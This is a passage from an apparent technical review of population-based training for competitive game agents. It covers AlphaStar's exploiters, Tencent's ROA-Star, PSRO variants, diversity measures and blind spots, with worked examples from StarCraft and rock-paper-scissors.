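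Training exploiters takes a lot of computing power. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, and each agent had the same hardware, so three quarters of the training hardware went to agents that DeepMind never intended to enter in matches. Zhang and colleagues cite this demand for computing power as the method's drawback.

### Why an exploiter can be easy to beat

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise. The friends play whatever exposes the player's flaws, rather than trying to beat every possible opponent.

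Suppose a main exploiter learns a cannon rush that beats the main agents in 75% of games but loses to anyone who scouts early. The program saves a copy because the exploiter has passed the 70% mark against the main agents, even though its average result against the league may be terrible. Prioritised sampling then gives the main agents many games against that copy until they learn to scout. If they later forget how to stop the rush, they can face it again in the 15% of games reserved for such opponents. The exploiter's own weakness against early scouting doesn't need fixing, because its purpose is to expose weaknesses in the main agents.

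Exploiters would have a much harder task if they had to be robust against every opponent, because they would need to learn many defences as well as their one attack. They would probably also drift towards the same safe play as the main agent. Resets help for a similar reason. An exploiter that kept training might keep refining one plan, but a reset lets it choose again from the whole range of imitated human play.

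The results of AlphaStar's league show how specialised the exploiters were. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference arises because main agents were a minority, making up roughly a little over a quarter of the league's players, judging by the schedule for saving copies. On that estimate, about one in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 trios of main agents. The main agents could therefore be ranked almost consistently, while the exploiters had many specific strengths and weaknesses.

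### What exploiters added in the 2019 experiment

Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles in the reduced version of the training. They started with main agents alone, then added main exploiters, then league exploiters.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

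Both figures rise at each step. Exploiters added 284 Elo points in total, far more than the 21 points that separated mixed training from pure self-play. On the usual chess scale, a 284-point lead gives an expected win rate of 84%. The formula printed in the AlphaStar paper uses e instead of 10, which lowers the expected win rate to 67%.

A league with exploiters can have a higher relative population performance simply because it includes the exploiters themselves. The Elo ratings cover only the main agents, so they are better evidence that training with exploiters improved those agents. But the test opponents were 17 agents trained on particular human strategies, 20 early main agents from the full league and 20 early league exploiters. The test was not neutral, because only the third league had trained against league exploiters, which made up more than a third of the opponents.

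The experiment also doesn't show that exploiters are the best use of the extra computation. The researchers limited training to 10 billion steps, but if that limit applied to each agent, a league with more agents used more computation in total. A fair test would train the main agents alone with the same total computation.

### Checks for cycling in the full league

The league's Nash equilibrium gave little weight to old players, and even strong agents did not stay in it for long. Main agent 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when the program saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, after newer agents had completely overtaken it. The main agents also consistently beat older main agents and exploiters.

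This evidence comes entirely from inside the league, so the results against 17 held-out agents, which DeepMind trained without exploiters, are a useful check. According to the main text, the main agents performed better against these held-out agents as training went on, and the axis of the relevant chart, "Validation strategies beaten", is consistent with that. The chart's caption evidently reverses the two sides when it describes a steady rise in the proportion of held-out agents "that beat the main agents" in more than 80 of 160 games, which would mean that AlphaStar was getting worse.

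With that corrected, the chart is good evidence of progress, although the held-out opponents' strategies were probably more familiar to the main agents than the opponents themselves. In part of their training, the main agents received descriptions of human openings and a reward for following them, so openings similar to the held-out opponents' could have appeared in self-play.

### Too few weaknesses or too little time

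The main exploiters did worse as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were robust, while Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters' search was failing. The league's design would produce a decline in either case, because a main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps before its next reset, however long the main agents have been training. By the end of AlphaStar's run, each main agent had trained for about 190 billion steps, nearly 50 times as many.

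As the main agent trains, an exploiter can become less likely to find a weakness that is still there. In the first week, a clumsy cannon rush may win some games, and the exploiter can improve it from there. By the sixth week, the main agent may defeat every clumsy version but still lose to a good one. The exploiter then gets no reward for the clumsy attempts it needs to make before it can learn the good version.

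When the time runs out, the program saves the exploiter whether or not it has succeeded. *DiffFP* describes this as a general problem in which a limited budget cuts short the training of best responses and fills the population with under-trained policies. Prioritised sampling rarely selects such weak players, so they may do little harm, but the main agent learns almost nothing from them.

Both readings find support in the AlphaStar results. Han and colleagues note that its main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agent later in training, and argue that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. But they also note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger even though they returned to the imitation policy about every two days, so restarting evidently did not prevent improvement. DeepMind's chart of the main exploiters' decline shows their ratings against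 the whole league. An exploiter that beats the main agent but loses to everyone else gets a low rating by that measure, so part of the decline could mean that later exploiters used narrower strategies.

A more direct check is to freeze the main agent and give a new exploiter enough time to train against it. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games such as Street Fighter, did this with agents from several training methods. Each exploiter trained until it stopped improving, and those facing league-trained agents won about 94% of their games. The league-trained agents had trained for more than 600 million steps. *FightLadder* concluded that league training helped but left agents far from an equilibrium. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), which uses competitive Pokémon, exploiters started from a policy that imitated human players, as AlphaStar's did. After three million steps, they won about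 100% of games against the strongest agent in each of four settings.

These games are much shorter than StarCraft, and their agents may have been weaker relative to the best possible play, so we can infer little from these experiments about how many weaknesses AlphaStar had. But they show that an agent can be the strongest in its group, or have been trained in a league, and still lose almost every game to an opponent trained specifically against it.

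### Tencent's specialised exploiters

The time problem was severe in Tencent's first StarCraft league. Exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agents, and the main agents settled on early rushes. In response, Han and colleagues gave the exploiters better starting points and let the promising ones continue training.

A specific exploiter starts from one of six variants of the imitation policy. Each variant was trained on human games that featured a particular unit, upgrade or plan, such as flying Mutalisks, Lurkers (which attack from underground) or an early attack with workers. The exploiter then trains against the main agent, with an extra penalty for drifting from its starting policy. One that starts from the Mutalisk variant can already build Mutalisks, so it doesn't have to discover them through thousands of random decisions.

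Two further types changed what happens at a reset:

- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever past exploiter of its type does best against the main agent. This gives a strong plan more time, but can fill the league with near-copies of it. In trials, this caused sudden changes in the main agent's predictions of whether it would win.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues only from a past exploiter that wins 20–50% of games against the main agent. If one candidate wins 48% and another 40%, it continues from the first. If there is no such candidate, it returns to its initial policy. An exploiter that already wins more than half its games is left for the main agent to learn from.

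The longest run used eight exploiters, all following the adaptive rule. Six began with the specialised policies and two with the general one. Over 57 days, the run saved 452 exploiters and 124 main agents. In a tournament among half of the saved players, the exploiters remained competitive with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half of its games against every past player except a few of the most recent exploiters. Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, these exploiters were still finding ways to win near the end.

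Han and colleagues compared their new league with a copy of AlphaStar's over one week. The copy split its exploiters' share of the hardware among four agents, and the new league split its share among eight. On the final day, the new league's exploiters used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades than the copy's, which concentrated on a few. Measured by relative population performance, the new league's main agents were clearly better than the copy's, but the league as a whole was only slightly better.

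The league as a whole gained only a little, but the exploiters are only a means of training the main agent. Han and colleagues point out that the main agent was weak in the first week, so the exploiters easily won more than half their games and had to start again. The comparison can't show which change mattered, because the new league had more exploiters, different starting policies and a different reset rule all at once.

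By day 57, the main agent changed its army to suit its opponent. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, more Overseers (flying scouts) against Lurkers, and Zerglings and Banelings against an early attack with the same units. This was only partly due to the exploiters, because the researchers had also trained the main agent to follow a few hand-written rules. One was to prepare for aircraft after seeing an enemy flyer and another was to make Overseers after seeing Lurkers, but there was no such rule for Zerglings.

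### ROA-Star: giving each exploiter a target strategy

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, took the idea further in 2023 with ROA-Star, a system that plays Protoss. They grouped about 121,000 human games by opening and selected 193 strategies. Each strategy lists the first 20 units and buildings a player made, plus what else appeared during the game. As in AlphaStar, the main agent practises following these strategies. The training program also records how often the main agent wins with each strategy and how far, on average, its build order departs from the one listed.

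These records guide two new types of exploiter:

| | Exploitative | Explorative |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts from** | The latest main agent | The imitation policy |
| **Target strategy** | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
| **Weakness sought** | Poor control of units in a familiar kind of game | A neglected plan |

The program gives an exploiter one strategy, and the exploiter trains only on that strategy until the next reset. Half of the resets produce an explorative exploiter, 30% an exploitative one and 20% an ordinary AlphaStar exploiter with no target.

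An explorative exploiter needs a stricter reward than AlphaStar's main agent had. AlphaStar rewarded an agent for making its build order similar to the target, so the agent could earn most of the reward by building the common units and leaving out the one crucial building. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and adds a training signal that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six neglected strategies. Exploiters that had made every earlier item correctly also made the last one correctly in 50–80% of cases with ROA-Star's method, and in none with AlphaStar's reward.

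The other change gives the agents more information about their opponents. The researchers trained a separate network on human games to use what is visible to predict hidden facts about the opponent, such as how many of each unit it has and whether it has buildings outside its main base. Every agent in the league receives this network's internal summary of the opponent's strategy. Agents also earn a scouting reward when the predictions become more accurate during the next 30 seconds. An exploiter can beat a main agent that fails to scout, but that loss comes long after the mistake, while the scouting reward comes much sooner.

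Huang and colleagues tested this change separately by adding it to their copy of AlphaStar. They trained versions with and without the change for five days, then played both against opponents with fixed strategies.

| Opponent's strategy | Copy of AlphaStar | With opponent prediction and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack (flying units) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templars from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
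| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

The main agent was seriously weak against the Stalkers, but with better information its results were roughly even. A main agent can therefore lose to a strategy because it recognises the danger too late, and adding more exploiters may not be enough to fix that.

### The ten-day comparison

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing resources. Each system's final main agent then played 100 games against every player from both leagues.

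| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate of the main agent | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate of the main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance of the league | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The copy and ROA-Star's main agent differ much more in their worst results than in their averages. The copy won most of its games, but only one in a hundred against one opponent. No player in either league beat ROA-Star's main agent in more than 56% of games.

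This supports the view that AlphaStar-style exploiters can fail to find weaknesses that exist. It doesn't prove this about AlphaStar itself, because the baseline is a copy that the researchers trained themselves, using only Protoss games and a single map. Each agent processed about 11,000 steps per second, or about 9.5 billion in ten days, a twentieth of what AlphaStar's main agents had. ROA-Star's main exploiters also had at most 400 million steps between resets, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the copy used the same setting, its exploiters had far fewer steps to find weaknesses before each reset than AlphaStar's could have.

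The worst result is also hard to interpret, because Huang and colleagues don't name the opponent. If it was a ROA-Star exploiter, the copy's own exploiters had probably missed a weakness. If it was ROA-Star's main agent, the result might only reflect a large difference in strength. If it was a player from the copy's own league, the copy's exploiters had found a weakness, but its main agent had failed to learn from it.

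They also observe that ROA-Star's league always contained opponents about as strong as its main agent, whereas the copy's exploiters fell behind theirs. This is partly because an exploitative exploiter starts as a duplicate of the latest main agent, so its results begin roughly even whether or not it discovers anything. It is more informative that the exploiters used a wider range of strategies, including attacks from buildings hidden near the enemy base. Five-day experiments tested the new exploiters separately from the scouting changes. Giving exploiters random target strategies improved the main agent's worst result, and choosing the targets from the records improved it further.

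### Exploiter methods since 2023

Another way to help an exploiter is to reward it before the end of the game. In *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), the exploiter earns a reward at each step for lowering the best result that its opponent's network predicts for any available action. Exploiters with this reward learned faster than standard ones in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Atari Boxing and a league for the commercial fighting game For Honor. Because the reward depends on the opponent's own predictions, blind spots could be harder to find. If an opponent wrongly expects to beat a cannon rush, its predictions will stay high while the exploiter builds the cannons, and the exploiter will earn little reward for building them.

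The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Nash-DQN-Exploiter, a method that trains the main agent and an exploiter more closely together. The main agent's network predicts the result of each pair of moves, and the agent plays the equilibrium strategy that follows from those predictions. Both players did this in the training games of an earlier version, but the opponent is now an exploiter that plays the best response to the main agent's strategy. This steers the games towards situations the main agent still handles badly.

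Exploiters can also have more information than their target. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a rule by which an agent adjusts its policy during play. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze the rule and train a new exploiter, which sees the agent's current policy before choosing its own. They then combine all the exploiters trained so far into a mixture, weighted to be as hard as possible for earlier versions of the rule. The rule continues training against this mixture, copies of itself, simple learners and fixed strategies. Seeing the agent's policy first makes it easier for an exploiter to find a weakness, and the growing mixture keeps exposing the rule to old exploits.

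*Learning to Contest* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement, using agents that share a resource and try to deter free riders. Its measure of exploitability is 1 for a fair outcome and 6 for agents with no protection. Training against a fixed opponent that always claims the resource reduced exploitability to between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how wasteful conflict was. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced it to between 1.20 and 1.51. Agents trained against the fixed opponent learned to resist but did not learn when resisting was worthwhile. The setting is cooperative and far smaller than StarCraft, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

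In *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model writes a game-playing program to beat a fixed opponent and can revise the program after each of five rounds of 30 games. A single revision can introduce an entirely new plan, which a neural-network exploiter would usually have to reach through many small updates. In two of the three test conditions, the model also receives the opponent's source code or a reconstruction of it. The instructions then discourage tricks that would work only against that exact code, because a trivial change to the opponent could defeat such a trick without fixing the underlying weakness.

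## Diversity: what it takes for a population to cover a game

Exploiters find the gaps in a population by attacking it. Researchers have also tried to prevent gaps by making the population diverse. But they use "diversity" to mean several different properties, some of which do little to make agents harder to exploit.

### Behaviour, results and coverage

A population has diverse behaviour if its members do different things, such as building different units or attacking at different times. It has diverse results if its members win and lose against different opponents, so that their rows in the payoff matrix differ. It has good coverage if some mixture of its members is hard to exploit.

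Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, measure coverage by population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best mixture that the members allow:

PE(P) = min over mixtures σ of members of P of exploitability(σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, it gives these values:

| Population | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
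| Ten rock players with different hand movements | Any | 1 |
| Rock and paper | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 each | 0 |

The ten rock players move their hands differently, but paper beats them all. Adding a paper player therefore improves the population's coverage, but adding an eleventh rock player with a new hand movement does not.

A population can have diverse results and still share one weakness. Imagine twenty Protoss players who build different armies and attack along different routes. Some beat others in cycles, so the payoff matrix looks varied. But none of them builds anything that reveals invisible units, so a good attack with Dark Templar, which are invisible, beats each of them in 90% of games. Choosing among the twenty at random doesn't help, because the attack wins 90% of games whichever player is chosen.

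Behaviour is also hard to attribute in a competitive game, because it depends on both players. In a cat-and-mouse game, a mouse may take a new path only because the cat chased it differently. Anne and colleagues therefore changed an algorithm that evolves the two sides of a game in turn. It originally chose the next round's opponents for their varied behaviour. In the new version, every candidate plays a tournament against the previous opponents, and two mice count as different if their results rank the cats differently. Choosing opponents from tournament results improved quality and diversity in Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders. The tournament can compare only strategies that evolution has found, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

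### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a method for building up coverage step by step. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a generalisation of an older algorithm called double oracle. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play the members of the population against one another and fill in the payoff matrix.
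2. Calculate an opponent mixture from the matrix, usually its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy to score as highly as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1.

Starting from a single rock player, the method solves rock-paper-scissors in two additions:

| Population | Equilibrium of its payoff matrix | Best response | Score of the best response |
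|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | Any move | 0 |

Simple self-play would go back to rock after scissors. PSRO does not, because the equilibrium now includes all three moves and no response beats that mixture.

The same reasoning works for any finite two-player zero-sum game. Suppose for simplicity that the game is symmetric, so its value is zero. No member of the population can earn more than zero against the equilibrium mixture of the payoff matrix, so any response that does must be new. The game has a finite number of deterministic strategies, so the method must eventually reach a mixture that none of them beats. That mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game.

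This guarantee requires exact best responses and may take a very long time to hold, because in the worst case the method has to add every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria often need fewer strategies, depending on how long a game lasts and how much hidden information it reveals.

### What the payoff matrix leaves out

PSRO chooses its training opponents from a matrix that contains no information about strategies outside the population. If the population contains only rock and paper, PSRO always plays paper, although a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper is much less exploitable.

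*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that PSRO can be very slow when its rule for choosing the opponent mixture uses only the payoff matrix. For any such rule and any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even though the equilibrium may need very few of them. In a game with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three, the rule may need 99 additions, while another rule could finish in at most five. But the faster rule has to know the payoffs of the full game, which nobody has in a large game. The proof also constructs each game to be hard for a particular rule, so it doesn't show that PSRO is this slow in typical games.

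Zhang and colleagues' method, Global PSRO, uses information from outside the matrix to choose which strategies to add. It trains responses to several opponent mixtures and estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. The mixtures have to differ considerably because a small change usually leaves the best response the same.

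In several two-player zero-sum games, Global PSRO came closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO while adding significantly fewer strategies. Its estimates of a population's strength still depend on trained opponents, so a population looks better than it is if training fails to find the strategy that beats it. Zhang and colleagues adjust the scores to make the selection less sensitive to such errors, but their proof that the method reaches equilibrium assumes exact best responses.

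An equilibrium mixture also often gives weak strategies no weight, so a new agent never trains against them and may play badly in the situations they create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies, including the one in training, and γ controls how much of the mixture goes to exploration. With ten policies and γ = 0.2, each policy appears in at least 2% of games.

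### How approximate responses stall the method

In a large game, step 3 is an ordinary training run, and it may miss the best response. In the invented StarCraft example, an early rush beats an economic opening in 95% of games and loses to an early defence in 65%. If the population contains only the rush and the economic opening, its equilibrium is to always rush, and the best response is the early defence. A training run too short to learn that defence might instead return another rush player, which wins only half its games against the equilibrium.

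The method adds this player, but the equilibrium of the new matrix still contains only rushes. The next run therefore has the same task as the last one, and if it starts from the same policy, it will probably fail the same way. The population can grow to a hundred rush players while population exploitability stays at 0.15 on the scale from −1 to +1.

When responses are exact, a new policy that only breaks even proves that the method has reached equilibrium, but when they are trained, it may only mean that the training failed. The same ambiguity affects estimates of exploitability, though here it also determines what the population learns next.

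Longer training runs help, but they take a lot of computation. Lanctot and colleagues note that each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, so they also tried training a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against the ones below it in a hierarchy. This saves time, but each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

### Effective diversity and the rectified-Nash rule

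Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a measure that would ignore agents who merely "lose in new and surprising ways". Their effective diversity counts only the members that the equilibrium uses, and only their wins:

d(P) = sum over all i and j of pᵢ · pⱼ · max(φ(i, j), 0)

Here pᵢ is the probability of member i at equilibrium and φ(i, j) is its average result against member j. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three winning pairs contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9, for a total of 1/3. In the StarCraft example, the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2 for the early defence, 1/3 for the rush and 1/6 for the economic opening. Each winning pair contributes 0.05, so the effective diversity is 0.15. If the rush beat both other plans, its equilibrium probability would be 1 and the effective diversity would be zero.

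By this measure, adding a duplicate strategy does not change a population's diversity. If a second copy of scissors is added, for example, the two copies share the probability that one had before.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the rectified-Nash rule in 2019 to increase effective diversity. Each member with a nonzero probability in the equilibrium trains only against the members it beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, an unreliable rock player trains against scissors and gets better at playing rock. Training against paper would instead make it more like scissors. If all three players trained against the opponent that beats them, they would become more alike and the population would be less diverse.

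The rectified rule can keep a population growing after ordinary PSRO has stopped. For example, a population might have three agents that specialise in rock, paper and scissors but play their moves unreliably. An even mixture of the three is already an equilibrium, so no response beats it. Under the rectified rule, each agent still gets better at its own speciality. Population exploitability is already zero, so this doesn't lower it, but it lets the population win more against weak opponents.

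Balduzzi and colleagues found that, in their version of Colonel Blotto, the rectified rule outperformed the other three methods they tried, including ordinary PSRO, across a wide range of training budgets. It also did best in Differentiable Lotto, a game in which players position servers to attract customers. The budgets included the training of new policies but not the matches needed to fill in the payoff matrix.

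The rule also has two weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if every agent has some small flaw that others do not share, the rule may produce a large population of specialists, each with one narrow trick. Yao and colleagues add that it may stop before it reaches equilibrium. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that earned 0.4 per game on average against each of the other three, ordinary PSRO would find it at once, because every other move only breaks even against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. Under the rectified rule, the rock player trains against rock and scissors, where rock averages 0.5 and the fourth move 0.4, so it stays with rock. Paper and scissors stay as they are for the same reason, and the population never learns the fourth move.

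The same example shows that a population with higher effective diversity can cover the game less well. Without the fourth move, the population has an effective diversity of 1/3 and a population exploitability of 0.4. Adding the move reduces both to zero.

### Yao and colleagues' objection to measuring results

Effective diversity and several later measures describe a policy by its row of results against the opponents in the population. Training with these measures favors enlarging the set of rows that mixtures of the population's policies can produce. Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging this set is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability.

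Their counterexample gives the first player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which also beats the plain version of the same move. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. The first player has the first three policies below and can add one of the last two:

| First player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (not in the population) |
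|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Improved rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Improved paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Candidate:** improved scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Candidate:** half rock, half improved rock | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Improved scissors does exactly as well as plain scissors against the population and differs only against an opponent that the population lacks, so it adds nothing on a measure based on results against the population. The half-and-half policy scores higher on that measure because no mixture of the first three policies can match its results. But adding the half-and-half policy leaves the first player's guaranteed average at 0.2 per game, while adding improved scissors raises it to 1/3.

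Adding either policy does no harm in itself, since a mixture can give a useless policy no weight. But each addition takes a training run, and choosing by this measure uses that run on the wrong candidate. Yao and colleagues also note that an agent rewarded for unusual results may learn to lose on purpose.

### Policy-space diversity

Yao and colleagues propose comparing what policies do instead of how they score. In each round, their version of PSRO trains the new policy to maximise

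score against the opponent mixture + λ × distance to the nearest mixture of existing members

The distance measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations that come up in play. The weight λ sets how much novelty counts relative to winning, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary PSRO.

Any mixture of existing members has a distance of zero. A new policy that beats the current opponent mixture scores better than all of these mixtures and also has a greater distance. Training that finds the true maximum will therefore always add a new policy until the population contains an equilibrium.

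The proof guarantees that enlarging the set of available mixtures never raises population exploitability, but not that each addition lowers it. For example, adding an eleventh way of showing rock enlarges the set without making the population less exploitable. Policy-space diversity measures behaviour, so it can reward differences that don't affect results, and the score against opponents is needed to keep the diversity useful.

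In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the exploitability of the final population depended heavily on the balance. They calculated it for several weights in two games, Leduc poker and an abstract game in which a good player has to combine seven separate strategies.

| Game | No diversity term | Best weight | Largest weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-strategy game | 0.409 | 0.017 (λ = 2) | 0.082 (λ = 50) |
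| Leduc poker | 0.590 | 0.356 (λ = 0.5) | 0.664 (λ = 5) |

In the seven-strategy game, even a poorly chosen weight on novelty was far better than none. In Leduc poker, the improvement was smaller. Even the best result left exploitability well above zero, and too large a weight was worse than ordinary PSRO. Yao and colleagues give no method for choosing the weight, λ, in advance. Researchers can try several values in a game where they can calculate exploitability, but they can't calculate it in StarCraft.

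They also tested the method in a version of Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, that was too large for them to calculate exploitability in every round. The method's final agents won 58% of games against those from ordinary PSRO and 64% against those from the rectified-Nash rule. Ordinary PSRO beat the rectified rule in 61% of games, although the rectified rule had done better in Blotto. These win rates don't measure how exploitable the agents were.

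In Leduc poker, measuring the distance took only 7.9% of the computing time, compared with 59.9% for training responses and 31.3% for filling in the payoff matrix.

Another of their tests used a fixed payoff table of 888 players from AlphaStar's league. Their method reduced exploitability faster than the methods it was compared with, but every strategy was already in the table, so the test measured how well the methods choose among known strategies, not whether they can discover new ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* that researchers have tested most diversity-seeking versions of PSRO only on payoff tables of this kind.

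Jiang and colleagues diversify a population by training agents with different attitudes to risk. During training, they weight better-than-expected results by τ and worse-than-expected results by 1 − τ. A high τ produces an agent that pursues its best possible result, and a low τ produces one that guards against its worst. They report distinct styles of play and results as good as or better than those of other methods. This could keep both risk-seeking and cautious agents in a population, but each agent must still discover its strategies through its own training games.

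### Human games as an anchor

AlphaStar imported much of its variety from people. In 2019 Vinyals and colleagues measured what this contributed, using the reduced version of the training. They added the uses of human data one at a time:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
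| Also a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Also human strategies to follow during training | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, and StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" player is rated 418. Without human data, the agent was therefore weaker than the easiest computer opponent in the comparison.

Starting from human play and then training without the penalty added only 84 points over imitation alone. Including the penalty added another 380. The penalty keeps the agent's action probabilities close to those of the imitation policy throughout training, so a plan that people use doesn't disappear after a few losses. In the earlier example, it would keep the air plan in use long enough for the agent to improve at it.

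The final step, rewarding the agent for following human strategies, added 140 points. This reward exposes the agent and its opponents to plans that self-play alone might never produce.

The ratings probably favour human-like play, because the test opponents had learned from human data too, and some of them followed particular human strategies. The comparison also stopped after 10 billion steps, and an agent without human data might have narrowed the very large gap with more time.

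Human data covers the strategies people use, roughly as often as they use them. An agent anchored to that data inherits its gaps, because the penalty that preserves common human strategies also discourages winning ones that no human plays. Seeing a strategy in the data doesn't guarantee a good defence against it either, since strong players still beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes. Tencent's league also started from human games and still settled on early attacks.

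### Opponents from other training methods

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small drones to race through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second. One group trained against their own past checkpoints. To add variety, another group also raced against a fixed pool of policies from two other methods. Some of these policies had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones, while others had learned together in groups of four.

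Drones that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, because each had settled on its own racing line. When Geles and colleagues raced copies of one of these drones against each other, race completion fell to about 60%. The drones had learned to avoid particular partners, so a drone that hadn't trained with them was a hazard.

The researchers then simulated 64,000 races with four drones each, mixing policies from five training methods. Drones trained only against past checkpoints completed about 80% of the race on average, with an average lap time of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed pool of opponents to training made the drones safer and faster, with the highest completion rate of any method and an average lap time of 4.96 seconds.

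However, the test opponents came from the same training methods as the pool, so the drones had already practised against similar ones. Geles and colleagues also raced drones trained with the pool against a five-time Swiss champion, whose flying was not in the pool. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average. These races are a better test of unfamiliar opponents, but they involved only one person. They also can't show how much the pool contributed, because no drone trained solely on past checkpoints raced him.

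A pool of this kind includes policies with two faults that self-play may not produce, flying without regard for others and relying on familiar partners. But its policies were trained in the same simulator with the same basic algorithm, so if that algorithm never produces some way of overtaking, the pool will probably lack it too. Its policies also never improve or adapt to what the learning drone has learned.

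### Strategies written by language models

A large language model can propose a strategy without finding it through trial and error. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses this ability to add new strategies during self-play. Anne and colleagues describe a method of this kind in which language models write Python programs for both sides of a game between a pursuer and an evader. The method converts each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embeddings to measure how new the program is. Like the algorithm that evolved Core War programs, it keeps an archive in which each program competes mainly with similar ones.

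A new program can carry out a whole plan at once, so the method can test in a few games whether the plan works. This can avoid the problem that stopped the agent from learning the air plan.

The proposals cover strategies the model can derive from its training data, including ideas from other games. They are probably less useful in a game that people have rarely written about. Different runs may also share the model's tendencies, as may have happened in Core War.

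Another weakness of the archive is that it compares code, and two programs with very different code can play identically. Programs can also chase in different ways and still lose to the same sudden turn. The method can discover that turn only if the same language model also writes an evader that uses it.

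## Blind spots: losses to play that training never produced

A blind spot is a kind of play that beats an agent and that its training opponents never produced, or produced too rarely for the agent to learn to counter it. The weakness can last through months of training because no training opponent exploits it. The agent loses only later, when a person or a newly trained opponent plays that way.

### A fourth plan

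In a simpler version of the StarCraft example, a rush beats an economic opening in 80% of games, the economic opening beats an early defence in 80%, and the early defence beats the rush in 80%. The favoured plan in each matchup therefore scores an average of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1. An agent that picks evenly among the three plans breaks even against each of them, since 0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The game also allows an air attack that wins 80% of games against all three.

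| | Rush | Economy | Defence | Air attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Economy** | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Defence** | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Air attack** | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

The air attack earns 0.6 against each of the first three plans, so it averages 0.6 against any mixture of them. An agent that plays only those three plans can't protect itself by changing how often it plays each one.

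A population that never uses the air attack produces only the nine numbers in the top left corner of the table, and these would be the same if the game had no air attack. Ratings, equilibrium probabilities and effective diversity are all calculated from these numbers, so none of them can be used to tell the two games apart. The even mix has an exploitability of 0 in the small table and 0.6 in the full one, but somebody can discover this difference only by trying the air attack.

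### Never discovered, forgotten or too rare

A population can end up without a defence against the air attack in several ways. The agents may never have learned to attack from the air. Early agents may have learned to, and later ones learned to stop air attacks, but the defence faded once those attacks disappeared from training. Or air attacks may still occur, but so rarely that defending against them isn't worthwhile.

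Suppose anti-aircraft guns raise an agent's score against the air attack from −0.6 to 0, but cost resources and so lower its score against everything else by 0.02. If air attacks make up a share q of training games, the guns improve the agent's average only if

0.6q > 0.02(1 − q)

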